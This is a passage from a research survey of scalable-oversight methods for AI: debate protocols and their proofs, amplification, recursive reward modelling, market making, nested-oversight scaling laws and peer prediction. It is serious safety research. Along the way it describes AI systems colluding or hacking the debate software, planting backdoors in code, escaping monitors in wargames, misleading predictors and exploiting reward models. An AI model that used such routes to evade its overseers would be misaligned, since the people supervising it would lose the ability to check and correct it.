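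The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. They think the problem also limits amplification, a related method in which people answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats the problem as the main way debate training could fail. Later protocols have tried both small and robust arguments.

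### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments small enough to search. The proposer writes out every step, the critic checks them all and names the one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one, even if the argument has 1,000 steps.

The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need to do only modest work. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs computing time of about T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant regardless of the argument's length. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. These results require that the full argument exist in a form people could check step by step, and that the debaters can predict what a person would say about any step.

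People do not always agree, so a second version treats human judgements as probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the proposer reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because the proposer estimates a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at that study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The honest side is guaranteed to win only at least 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves the odds.

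This version also requires that small changes in people's answers do not add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define K as how far the probability of the conclusion can move, relative to the largest change in any single answer. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². Once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps, or 32 for a 1,000-step argument, the method saves little or no human judgement.

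Classic theorems show that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems fail when the computation depends on a source that one can only query, such as human judgement. Competition gets around this problem because a rival can point to the incorrect step.

The weakness, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that reasoning that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when written out for people. For example, a system that writes a large program would have to document why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

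### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make the critic's job easier. The critic (the "estimator") states how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw. The proposer (the "prover") then has to show that one of those estimates is wrong.

Suppose the proposer splits the flawed 1,000-step argument into ten parts of 100 steps. The critic knows that the conclusion is false but not why, so it says that exactly one part is wrong and gives each a 10% chance of being the wrong one. The proposer chooses a part, bets that the critic's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits it into ten smaller parts. The critic then estimates the chance that each of those is wrong, and they repeat this until one step is left for a person to check.

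In each round, the proposer gains if the new estimates differ from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if they differ in the other. The critic's score is the exact opposite. Since the proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either, it will probably pick a sound part, for which the critic's estimate of 10% was only ten percentage points too high. In the next round the estimates are off by about one point, and in the last by about a tenth of a point. The proposer therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw.

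This critic is rewarded more like a forecaster than like the critic who gains from every rejection. If it says that a sound part is probably wrong, the proposer can gain by betting against that estimate.

However, a dishonest critic could use the same trick against a sound argument. It could claim that exactly one of ten correct parts is wrong and give each a 10% chance of being the wrong one. Each estimate would be only slightly off, but the conclusion would come out false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments they call stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If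 the conclusion needs all ten parts to be right, ρ is 10.

An honest proposer with a stable argument d levels deep can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. In that example, for any given proposer, some critic with comparable computing power can limit its average reward to about 1/256 times the share of questions it answers correctly. A proposer that is right half the time then earns at most about 1/512, so it has a reason to improve. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the proposer's case even when the answer is right.

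These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still get individual questions wrong. They also assume that the proposer settles on a strategy and the critic then adapts to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The proof shows that a suitable critic exists by describing how to build one, but nobody can carry out the procedure because it requires the true answers. The bound on the critic's computing power also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts into which the proposer splits a claim. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

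### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems with simpler rules. The proposer splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If the critic then shows that the argument is too fragile, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. A person checks the last part reached.

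Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the proposer counted do not support it. A critic who picks one of those papers at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, without knowing in advance where the errors are. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would change the result, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The proposer loses in this case because the argument is too fragile.

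If an argument has d levels, a critic following these rules catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d per debate, so a false answer is unlikely to go uncaught over many debates. The table gives the figures for arguments three levels deep. In practice the designer would limit ρ to exclude the table's last two values.

| How each claim depends on its parts | ρ | Parts at the bottom level | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 99% chance |
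|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, two-thirds said to be true | about 4 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| All 10 must be true | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 |
| Majority of 99, only 50 said to be true | 50 | 970,299 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |

When every step in the 1,000-step chain must be true, debate takes more checks than reading the whole chain. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can reliably find the flaw with fewer than about ρ^d questions if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time. The obfuscated 1,000-step chain therefore remains unsolved within this framework. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to depend on every step being true, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

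Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol gives a guarantee for each question, and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But the reward gap in a single debate can be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a correct answer survives every debate, but a well-hidden false one may survive 63 of 64.

Arguments this robust may not need a competitor. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations that depend on human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result does not change when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

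### Learning the judge's rule

These proofs describe what the debaters should do, but mostly not how they learn to do it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who do not know the judge's rule and have to learn it from verdicts. In each round, the proposer gives one of two answers to a question, the two sides argue, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The debaters are never told whether the answer was correct.

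Earlier theory uses a constant-sum rule, so the critic loses every round in which the judge accepts the answer. Lechner and colleagues show that this rule gives the critic no guidance if it tries to minimise its worst-case loss. In the worst case, the proposer gives a correct answer with an irrefutable argument every time, and the critic loses every round whatever it does. All its strategies, including agreeing with everything, therefore have the same worst-case loss.

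One proposal is to score the critic by regret instead, which leaves out the rounds it could not have won. The number of wrong answers then provably never exceeds the sum of the proposer's and critic's regrets. If both keep their regret low, the proposer must be answering almost every question correctly.

In one of their examples, the same question comes up in every round, and the proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. With the first argument, the judge sees the truth whatever the critic says, and with the second, the judge believes the critic. The proposer starts with a random combination, so it has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. It changes its combination only after losing. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that starts this way never loses and gives the wrong answer in every round. The average over all starting combinations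 is then at least 250 wrong answers in 1,000 rounds. A critic that minimises regret always argues for the opposite answer, which limits the average to 1.5.

The useful critic in this example objects to every answer, including correct ones. It loses only when the proposer has both the right answer and the decisive argument, which is where the proposer should end up. A critic that faces a good proposer will lose most of its debates, so a low win rate does not show that it is a poor critic. It should be judged by whether it wins the debates it could have won.

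A designer cannot easily reward this directly, because that requires knowing which answers were irrefutable. The problem may be less serious in ordinary training, where a critic maximises its average reward against an actual proposer. In the example, objecting is also how the critic wins any round it can win, and leaving out the rounds it cannot win would not change that. The result is a stronger argument against choosing critics by their worst case, or by raw win rates against different proposers, than against ordinary training.

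Lechner and colleagues also found a case where debaters that minimise worst-case regret may get half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from the judge. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperation deserves more research, but they assume that the debaters aim to find the right answer. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both sides for honest behaviour and warned that they could collude on consistent-sounding lies, since the designer has no independent measure of honesty.

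### A test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper from an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. The proposer and the critic both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, though Guan and Hou also tried versions with three and eight billion. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The critic learned to match the judge's verdicts on the parts of each argument, and the proposer was trained by reinforcement learning.

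Neither the proposer nor the critic learned its role. The smallest critic's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and in a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter models, the critic's estimates stayed close to 50% even though it had the passage. The proposer's rewards were mostly negative or near zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. It often split claims into parts that had little to do with them, which made the judge's verdicts noisier, so both models had less to learn from.

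Guan and Hou match these failures to the theory's assumptions of accurate estimates, stable arguments, players that respond well to each other, and a reliable judge. They conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice, but they do not think this refutes the protocol. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation. Since the proposer hardly changed, the experiment shows more about how hard it is to get such training started than about what the models would eventually learn from the rewards. The critic even had an advantage that the protocol does not guarantee, because it trained directly on the judge's verdicts about the parts.

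### What the proofs leave out

The theorems mostly assume that the judge's answer to a simple enough question is correct, or at least a fair sample of human opinion. Real judges make systematic mistakes, and some have measurable biases. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether doubly-efficient debate can work if the judge answers some questions incorrectly.

Small judge error rates can have large effects. In the first row of the table, one loss in 293 debates is enough to reject an answer. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct final step just 1% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, an honest proposer has about a 95% chance of losing at least once. Lechner and colleagues find a similar problem in learning. In some of their examples, debaters that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge make a number proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts.

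*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for human error in its guarantees. Each application requires estimates of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a wrong impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can influence people by how they frame true evidence, and that proofs of correctness do not cover this.

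Most of the proofs also assume that training finds the equilibrium or gets close to it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accepts that training can only reach an approximate equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could go in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins.

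Finally, the proofs assume that the debaters compete. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) states this assumption for its debate experiments. A zero-sum score gives neither side a reason to help the other, but misaligned systems could still collude. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides always win. Its opponent could win by exposing the plan, but would have no reason to do so once the game was no longer zero-sum.

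## How competition fits into recursive oversight

The debates in the last section lead a limited judge from a large question to a small one. Other methods do this without an opponent. Debate and these other methods are all forms of recursive oversight, in which AI systems help judge other AI systems over several levels that end with a person.

### Iterated amplification

Someone who wants to know the biggest risk in a hundred-page design document but cannot take in all of it could split the question into parts, give each part to an assistant and combine the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a training method called iterated amplification.

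A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. At first the model's answers are random and don't help, so it just learns to copy the person's answers to easy questions. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the model can already answer, and the model learns to answer those too. If all goes well, the finished model approximates what a huge team of copies of the person would say. To save her time, another model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

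The copies in this process don't compete, because each answers its own subquestion and has no position to defend. In a debate, the system that answers a subquestion is also defending its answer to the main question, so it may have a reason to slant its answer to the subquestion.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments do not show whether people can split up messy real problems.

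In amplification, a competitor could help by choosing the subquestions. The model that asks them normally imitates a person, who may not think of the question that would expose a mistake. Irving and colleagues suggest training that model to look for inconsistencies in the answers instead. In their holiday example, a judge can compare any two destinations. If one model proposes Alaska and a rival names the best alternative, the judge would need only one comparison. Standard amplification has to halve the list repeatedly, which takes about ten levels for 1,000 destinations.

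### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts from RLHF. When the human rater can no longer judge an agent's work alone, an agent trained earlier helps.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating whole novels would take a person too long, so she first trains assistants to summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. The assistants' work is easier to judge, and she uses it to rate the novels. Each generation of agents can then help her rate the next. The method depends on evaluating work being easier than producing it, and on each assistant's task being simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate.

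These assistants don't have to oppose anyone. An assistant that reports a consistent plot can score as high as one that reports a hole in it, as long as the person finds each report accurate. A critic under the constant-sum rule, by contrast, has a reason to report a hole whether or not one exists. However, training an assistant on a person's approval brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because the assistant may learn to write summaries that only seem accurate.

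A competitor is more useful for finding what the evaluation leaves out. If a person evaluating an AI-written novel has assistants check plot and grammar but nobody checks for plagiarism, the AI writing the novel may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent suggest how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division omits. They also mention that the two agents could be copies of the same model competing with each other.

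### Checking every part or following one path

Suppose a question splits into three parts, each part splits into three more, and so on for five levels. This makes a tree with 3⁵ = 243 small questions, or leaves, at the bottom. Someone checking the whole answer would have to settle all 243 and combine the results to answer the 121 questions above them.

Amplification avoids doing this for every question. The model has already learned to answer the three parts directly, so the person sees only one split. But those answers are only as good as the training on the levels below.

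In a debate, the proposer answers the question and its three parts, and the critic picks the part it thinks is wrong. The proposer splits that part into three, the critic picks again, and after five steps one leaf remains for the judge to check. The judge must also confirm at each step that the three smaller answers support the larger one, for a total of six small checks instead of 364.

To save this much work, debate has to assume that the competitors choose the right path. If one leaf is wrong and the critic doesn't always know which branch contains it, the chance of reaching it falls quickly:

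| Chance of picking the faulty branch at each step | Chance of reaching the faulty leaf |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 33% (guessing) | 0.4% |

A critic that guesses does no better than a judge who checks one leaf at random. The critic saves the judge work only through what it knows. This is why the obfuscated arguments in the last section are so damaging, and why the critic in prover-estimator debate gives probabilities instead of a single accusation.

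Irving and colleagues compare the chosen path to a game of Go. An amateur cannot evaluate every possible game, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening is better. This holds only if the two sides are about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They would therefore use copies of the same model. They are less sure about questions that require weighing many kinds of evidence. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues expect this to work reliably only when the parts combine simply, as in addition.

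If the proposer writes out all 364 answers first, as in doubly-efficient debate, the critic can name the faulty one directly in nine bits. However, the transcript then grows with the size of the whole tree.

### Paying a model to change someone's mind

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposes a contest between two models, neither of which has to defend an answer. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will think about a question once she has heard all the arguments. The other, the trader, makes arguments meant to move that forecast as far as possible. They repeat this until the forecast stops changing. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

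Suppose the predictor forecasts a 70% chance that the person will end up answering yes. The trader makes an argument, the predictor lowers its forecast to 40%, and the trader earns a reward for the 30-point change. The name "trader" comes from prediction markets, where someone with this argument could buy "no" shares at 30 cents, make the argument, and sell the shares for 60. If nobody can make money this way, the price already reflects every argument that could affect it.

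Unlike a debater, which gains only when its own side wins, a trader gains from moving the forecast in either direction and can change sides at every step. The trader is contrarian by design because it is never rewarded for confirming a forecast. The predictor is rewarded for forecasting the person's final opinion, so it should learn to ignore a misleading argument if it expects someone to refute it later.

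This works only if the trader maximizes nothing beyond its next reward, a property called myopia. Suppose a trader has an honest argument that would raise the forecast from 50% to 90%. Making it at once earns 0.4. If the trader first misleads the predictor into saying 10% and then corrects the error, it earns 0.4 for the first change and 0.8 for the second, a total of 1.2. Hubinger also expects a far-sighted trader to release information in small pieces. He thinks myopia over single steps should be easier to verify than the kind that debate requires, where a debater must optimize for the current debate but not for later ones.

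Training might not settle on a stable forecast. Once the predictor anticipates every argument, the trader earns nothing, so it may do better by varying its arguments unpredictably. The method also measures the opinion a person ends up with, which may be false. Hubinger accepts that a person might still find false arguments more convincing than true ones, as in debate. He expects market making to do somewhat better because it accounts for every persuasive position, while a debate covers only two.

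A reader of the post objected that market making loses the main way debate reduces the person's work. Suppose the person has to add 243 numbers but can add only two at a time. A debate can settle the total in about eight steps by repeated halving, as with the count of primes. In market making, the person has to reach the right total herself. She has no reason to trust a trader's claim about half the list, so she needs roughly as many arguments as there are numbers.

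Hubinger later revised the procedure to let the trader query the predictor on other questions, so that it can cite the predictor's totals for the two halves. If those totals are right, the person only has to add them. But the trader can then argue in a circle. It could support the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the predictor's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that prediction by citing the first claim. A person can detect a circle this short, but not one in which each claim is a long calculation. Each claim therefore has to rest on simpler ones, which is easy to arrange for sums but much harder for questions about economic policy, for example.

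Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with existing language models. One copy of a model gave a probability that a claim was true, and another copy argued to shift it as far as possible, for up to ten rounds. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the final judgement was on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the first, depending on the benchmark. For GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5. However, the researchers did not train the models on the proposed rewards, and the predictor judged claims instead of forecasting a person's opinion. A model might also improve by reconsidering its answer ten times without the other copy's arguments, and comparing its first and final answers cannot separate the two effects.

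### Measuring the gap between overseer and overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games against one another, in which a "Houdini" tries to evade oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer by discussion and vote. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who plays the Guard, picks one without seeing the article the debaters have read. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that must still pass its tests, and the Guard reviews the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model narrates and decides whether the AI escaped.

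The results go into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results from past wins and losses. If the Houdini's rating is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the Guard is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 behind. Each model has separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

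| Game | Which side's rating rises faster with general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those. The ratings are more encouraging for debate, since more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. This pattern appeared on three of the four question sets, though each contained only 20 questions.

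In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of the faults they planted worked. They were no better at hiding the faults that did work. Judged by ratings alone, the models would have seemed to be getting better at deception, when they had mostly become better programmers.

The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, since the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted trends continue in a straight line. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and they deceived because their instructions told them to. The games can show how the odds of winning change as these models improve, but not whether a trained system would try to deceive, or how well it would deceive with practice.

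### Oversight in several steps

A large capability gap between an overseer and the model it oversees may be easier to cross in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

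Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and ratings in the game rise point for point with ability. Suppose also that overseers have a 600-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. If the first overseer faces the final system directly, it is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If oversight is split into five stages, with each system 200 points above its overseer in ability, the overseer is 400 points ahead at each stage and wins 91% of the time, so all five stages succeed 62% of the time.

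Without the 600-point advantage, using five stages lowers the chance of success from 0.3% for one direct attempt to 0.08%, because each stage has only a 24% chance and all five must succeed. Extra stages help only if the game favours the overseer when both sides are about equally able. Adding stages cannot create that advantage, but competition at each stage can if exposing a lie is easier than telling one.

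Even the favourable case fails 38% of the time, and the estimates in the table already use the best number of stages for each game. The risk grows if a developer has to repeat the process. A developer with a 10% chance of losing control each time is more likely than not to lose it by the seventh time.

### Whether mistakes accumulate

The calculation treats every stage as a separate contest with a clear winner, but a mistake at one stage can change the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors in one agent cause larger errors in the agent it helps to train, or whether training can correct them. They compare the hoped-for result to a proof by induction, in which each step preserves what the previous one established. Such a proof would need a bound on how fast the errors grow.

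Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect errors to spread when AI systems do alignment research. If agents invent a measure of alignment and train other systems to do well on it, any flaw in the measure that reviewers missed affects all later work that relies on it.

A competitor at the next level can catch a mistake that the previous level missed only if it has information that the previous level lacked. Suppose each of three levels catches 80% of the errors that reach it. If the levels miss errors independently, 0.8% get through. If all three have the same blind spots, 20% get through, the same as with one level. Copies of one model are well matched for debate, but they probably share many blind spots, and rewarding one copy for objecting does not help it find the mistake.

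Debate has an advantage over a chain of overseers. Even if a critic finds the faulty leaf of an argument only 59% of the time, the proposer loses often enough that honest answers may score better on average. In a chain, a flaw that one overseer misses can become part of the next overseer.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra levels of critique correct errors when nobody is rewarded for objecting. A critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own verdict, another critic reads two such critiques and does the same, and so on. When people critiqued other people's work, accuracy rose at each level. On a school mathematics test, it was 66% for direct answers, 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the next level. A majority vote among seven direct answers, which takes about as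 much work as the whole chain, reached 86%.

The results were less consistent when people judged AI systems on questions that people found hard. With the larger of two Qwen models on mathematics, people scored 44% unaided, 69% when they read the model's answers and 70% when they read its critiques, but 66% when they read its critiques of critiques. Critiques of critiques also lowered accuracy with the smaller model, on both mathematics and English. Each test had only 64 questions, so these drops amount to one to three questions. That isn't enough to show that deeper levels do harm, but there is no sign that the gains continue. AI systems were also notably weak at higher-order criticism when working without people.

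### Training evaluators and agents in a league

Another way to handle accumulating errors is to keep training the evaluator along with the agent. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score fell sharply, because the agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes. When people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct such mistakes as the agent finds them.

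An oversight league would automate this correction. The argument is that a sufficiently capable agent can exploit any fixed evaluator and people cannot improve fast enough to keep up, so the evaluator has to improve at least as fast as the agent. In a league, the agent trains to find weaknesses in the evaluator, and the evaluator trains to recognise the agent's tricks. Both also practise against older versions of each other so that they don't forget how to handle old tricks. The idea comes partly from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, which trained against a pool of opponents. A league could also help with the cycles that worried Irving and colleagues, in which debaters forget how to expose lies once their opponents stop lying.

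The argument holds only if the evaluator stays slightly ahead of the agent throughout training, because an agent that pulls ahead even briefly may be able to hide its exploits and keep its lead. The evaluator therefore gets extra training that the agent does not. For example, developers can search for inputs that earn the highest possible score from the evaluator and then teach it to reject the absurd ones. They can also simulate the agent's next few rounds of training and prepare the evaluator for them.

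The weak point is how the evaluator learns that an output was a trick. In *StarCraft*, the rules determine the winner, but a league without ground truth needs another way to identify bad outputs. One option is to train the evaluator to tell the agent's work from a person's, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network makes images and another is trained to spot the fakes. This rewards the agent for seeming human, even when a person would have made a mistake. Competition can make both sides better at whatever the score measures, but it cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing. A league therefore still needs outside correction, such as a person's judgement on cases small enough to check.

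## Scoring answers by how well they predict one another

Someone running a league has to recognise bad outputs. Peer prediction tries to avoid that requirement by treating answers as evidence about one another. If two systems answer the same question without seeing each other's work, whatever their answers share probably comes from the question. A designer can reward this overlap without deciding which answer is right.

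### From product ratings to truth serum

Economists developed this idea for use with people. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a way to get honest product reviews when nobody can check them. The scheme turns each rating into a forecast of another customer's rating, then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the reviewer according to how good the forecast was.

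Suppose a satisfied customer should expect the next customer to report "good" 80% of the time, and a dissatisfied one 40% of the time. The scheme treats a rating of "good" as a forecast of 80%. Under the quadratic rule, a satisfied customer scores 0.84 on average by telling the truth and 0.68 by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

The scheme has two weaknesses. Its operator must know the 80% and the 40% in advance. And if all customers say "good" whatever they think, each scores 0.96, which is more than they would score by answering honestly. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this second weakness as a general problem with peer prediction, because truth-telling is one equilibrium among many and uninformative equilibria can give scores at least as high.

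*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need to know the probabilities by asking the respondents for them. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the answers to its predicted share. Respondents also get a separate score for predicting accurately.

Suppose 100 students are asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Sixty include the false solution −2 and answer 1, and forty correctly answer 3. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes a "false consensus effect", in which people who give an answer expect others to give it too. So the sixty might predict that only 15% will answer 3, while the forty predict 40%. The geometric average of all the predictions is 22% for 3 and 74% for 1. Each answer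 earns the natural log of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so each 3 earns log(0.40/0.22), or about 0.59, and each 1 earns −0.21. The answer 3 scores higher because it is more common than the students predicted.

Prelec proves that truthful answers earn the highest expected score even for people who expect to be in the minority. The proof assumes many respondents with the same prior beliefs. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for rankings, such as those people give when comparing AI outputs. Its simpler rule rewards each person for agreeing with one randomly chosen peer about which of two items is better.

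### Source, target and expert

In the method of Qiu and colleagues, the separate expert model does the predicting. The systems under evaluation take turns as the source, whose answer earns the score, and the target, whose answer the expert tries to predict. The expert's prompt calls them Alice and Bob, two students who answer independently, and includes three earlier questions with both students' answers. The source's score for improving the expert's prediction is

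log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The algorithm adds up these scores over all targets and experts. A system gets no score as a target, but it does not know its role when it writes its answer. An expert can receive the sum of the two logarithms as a reward, which encourages it to report honest probabilities. Qiu and colleagues did not use this reward in their experiments because they assumed that weak experts would be honest.

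Suppose two systems, a source and a target, answer a yes-or-no question, and the expert initially gives each answer a 50% chance. If the source answers "yes", the expert takes the answer as honest and raises the chance that the target also answers "yes" to 80%. It treats "no" the same way. If the two answers match, the source scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If they differ, it scores log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. An honest source matches 80% of the time and averages 0.19. A source that answers at random averages −0.22, and one that always reverses its answer averages −0.64.

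Matching on a rare answer pays more. Suppose each system honestly answers "no" only 10% of the time, but if one does, the chance that the other does too is 50%. Matching on "no" earns log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, while matching on "yes" earns only 0.05, because the expert expected "yes" anyway. Any mismatch costs 0.59. The average scores are:

| What the source honestly believes | Average score for saying "yes" | Average score for saying "no" |
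|---|---|---|
| "Yes", the common answer | 0.01 | −0.47 |
| "No", the rare answer | −0.27 | 0.51 |

A source should give the rare answer if it believes it. One that picks the rare answer only to be different loses, because the target's answer rarely supports it. This incentive is better than the one in the contest that rewarded a system only for being right where a rival was wrong, since that contest could favor giving an answer the system thought less likely. A source that answers "yes" to everything averages −0.02, or exactly 0 if the expert learns to ignore it.

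### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning all the systems and experts agree on how likely each combination of honest answers is. The algorithm does not need these probabilities. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for the systems to answer honestly and for the experts to report their probabilities honestly, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payment.

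In that equilibrium, a source's average score against each target is the mutual information between their answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In the first example, it is 0.19. By the data-processing inequality, a system that learns nothing new cannot increase this information by altering its answer, so lying, leaving things out and adding noise cannot raise the score.

Real models do not share exactly the same prior, because they learn from different data. The second theorem lets priors vary, provided that they all come from the same population and the differences between them are bounded. With enough systems and experts, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating from it.

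The theorem's guarantee can require large groups of systems and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, priors differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and one system's answer changes the probability of another's by at most the same factor. For ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence, the guarantee then requires about 1,470 systems and as many experts. One step of the proof divides by ε² where the theorem divides by ε, and using ε² would make these numbers several times larger. These group sizes are sufficient, so smaller groups may also work, but the theorem does not cover groups as small as those in the experiments.

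### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues first tested whether the scores could repair a model that had learned to deceive. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To make corrective training data, they had four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The only expert was a 0.135-billion-parameter model. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, and training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on quality grades from the same 0.135-billion-parameter model, or from a 7-billion-parameter judge, worked less well.

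Three of the four copies were honest, so favouring answers that resembled the majority might also have helped. Qiu and colleagues checked for this in a separate evaluation with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families. Peer prediction could still distinguish the honest models from the deceptive ones, but this evaluation involved no training.

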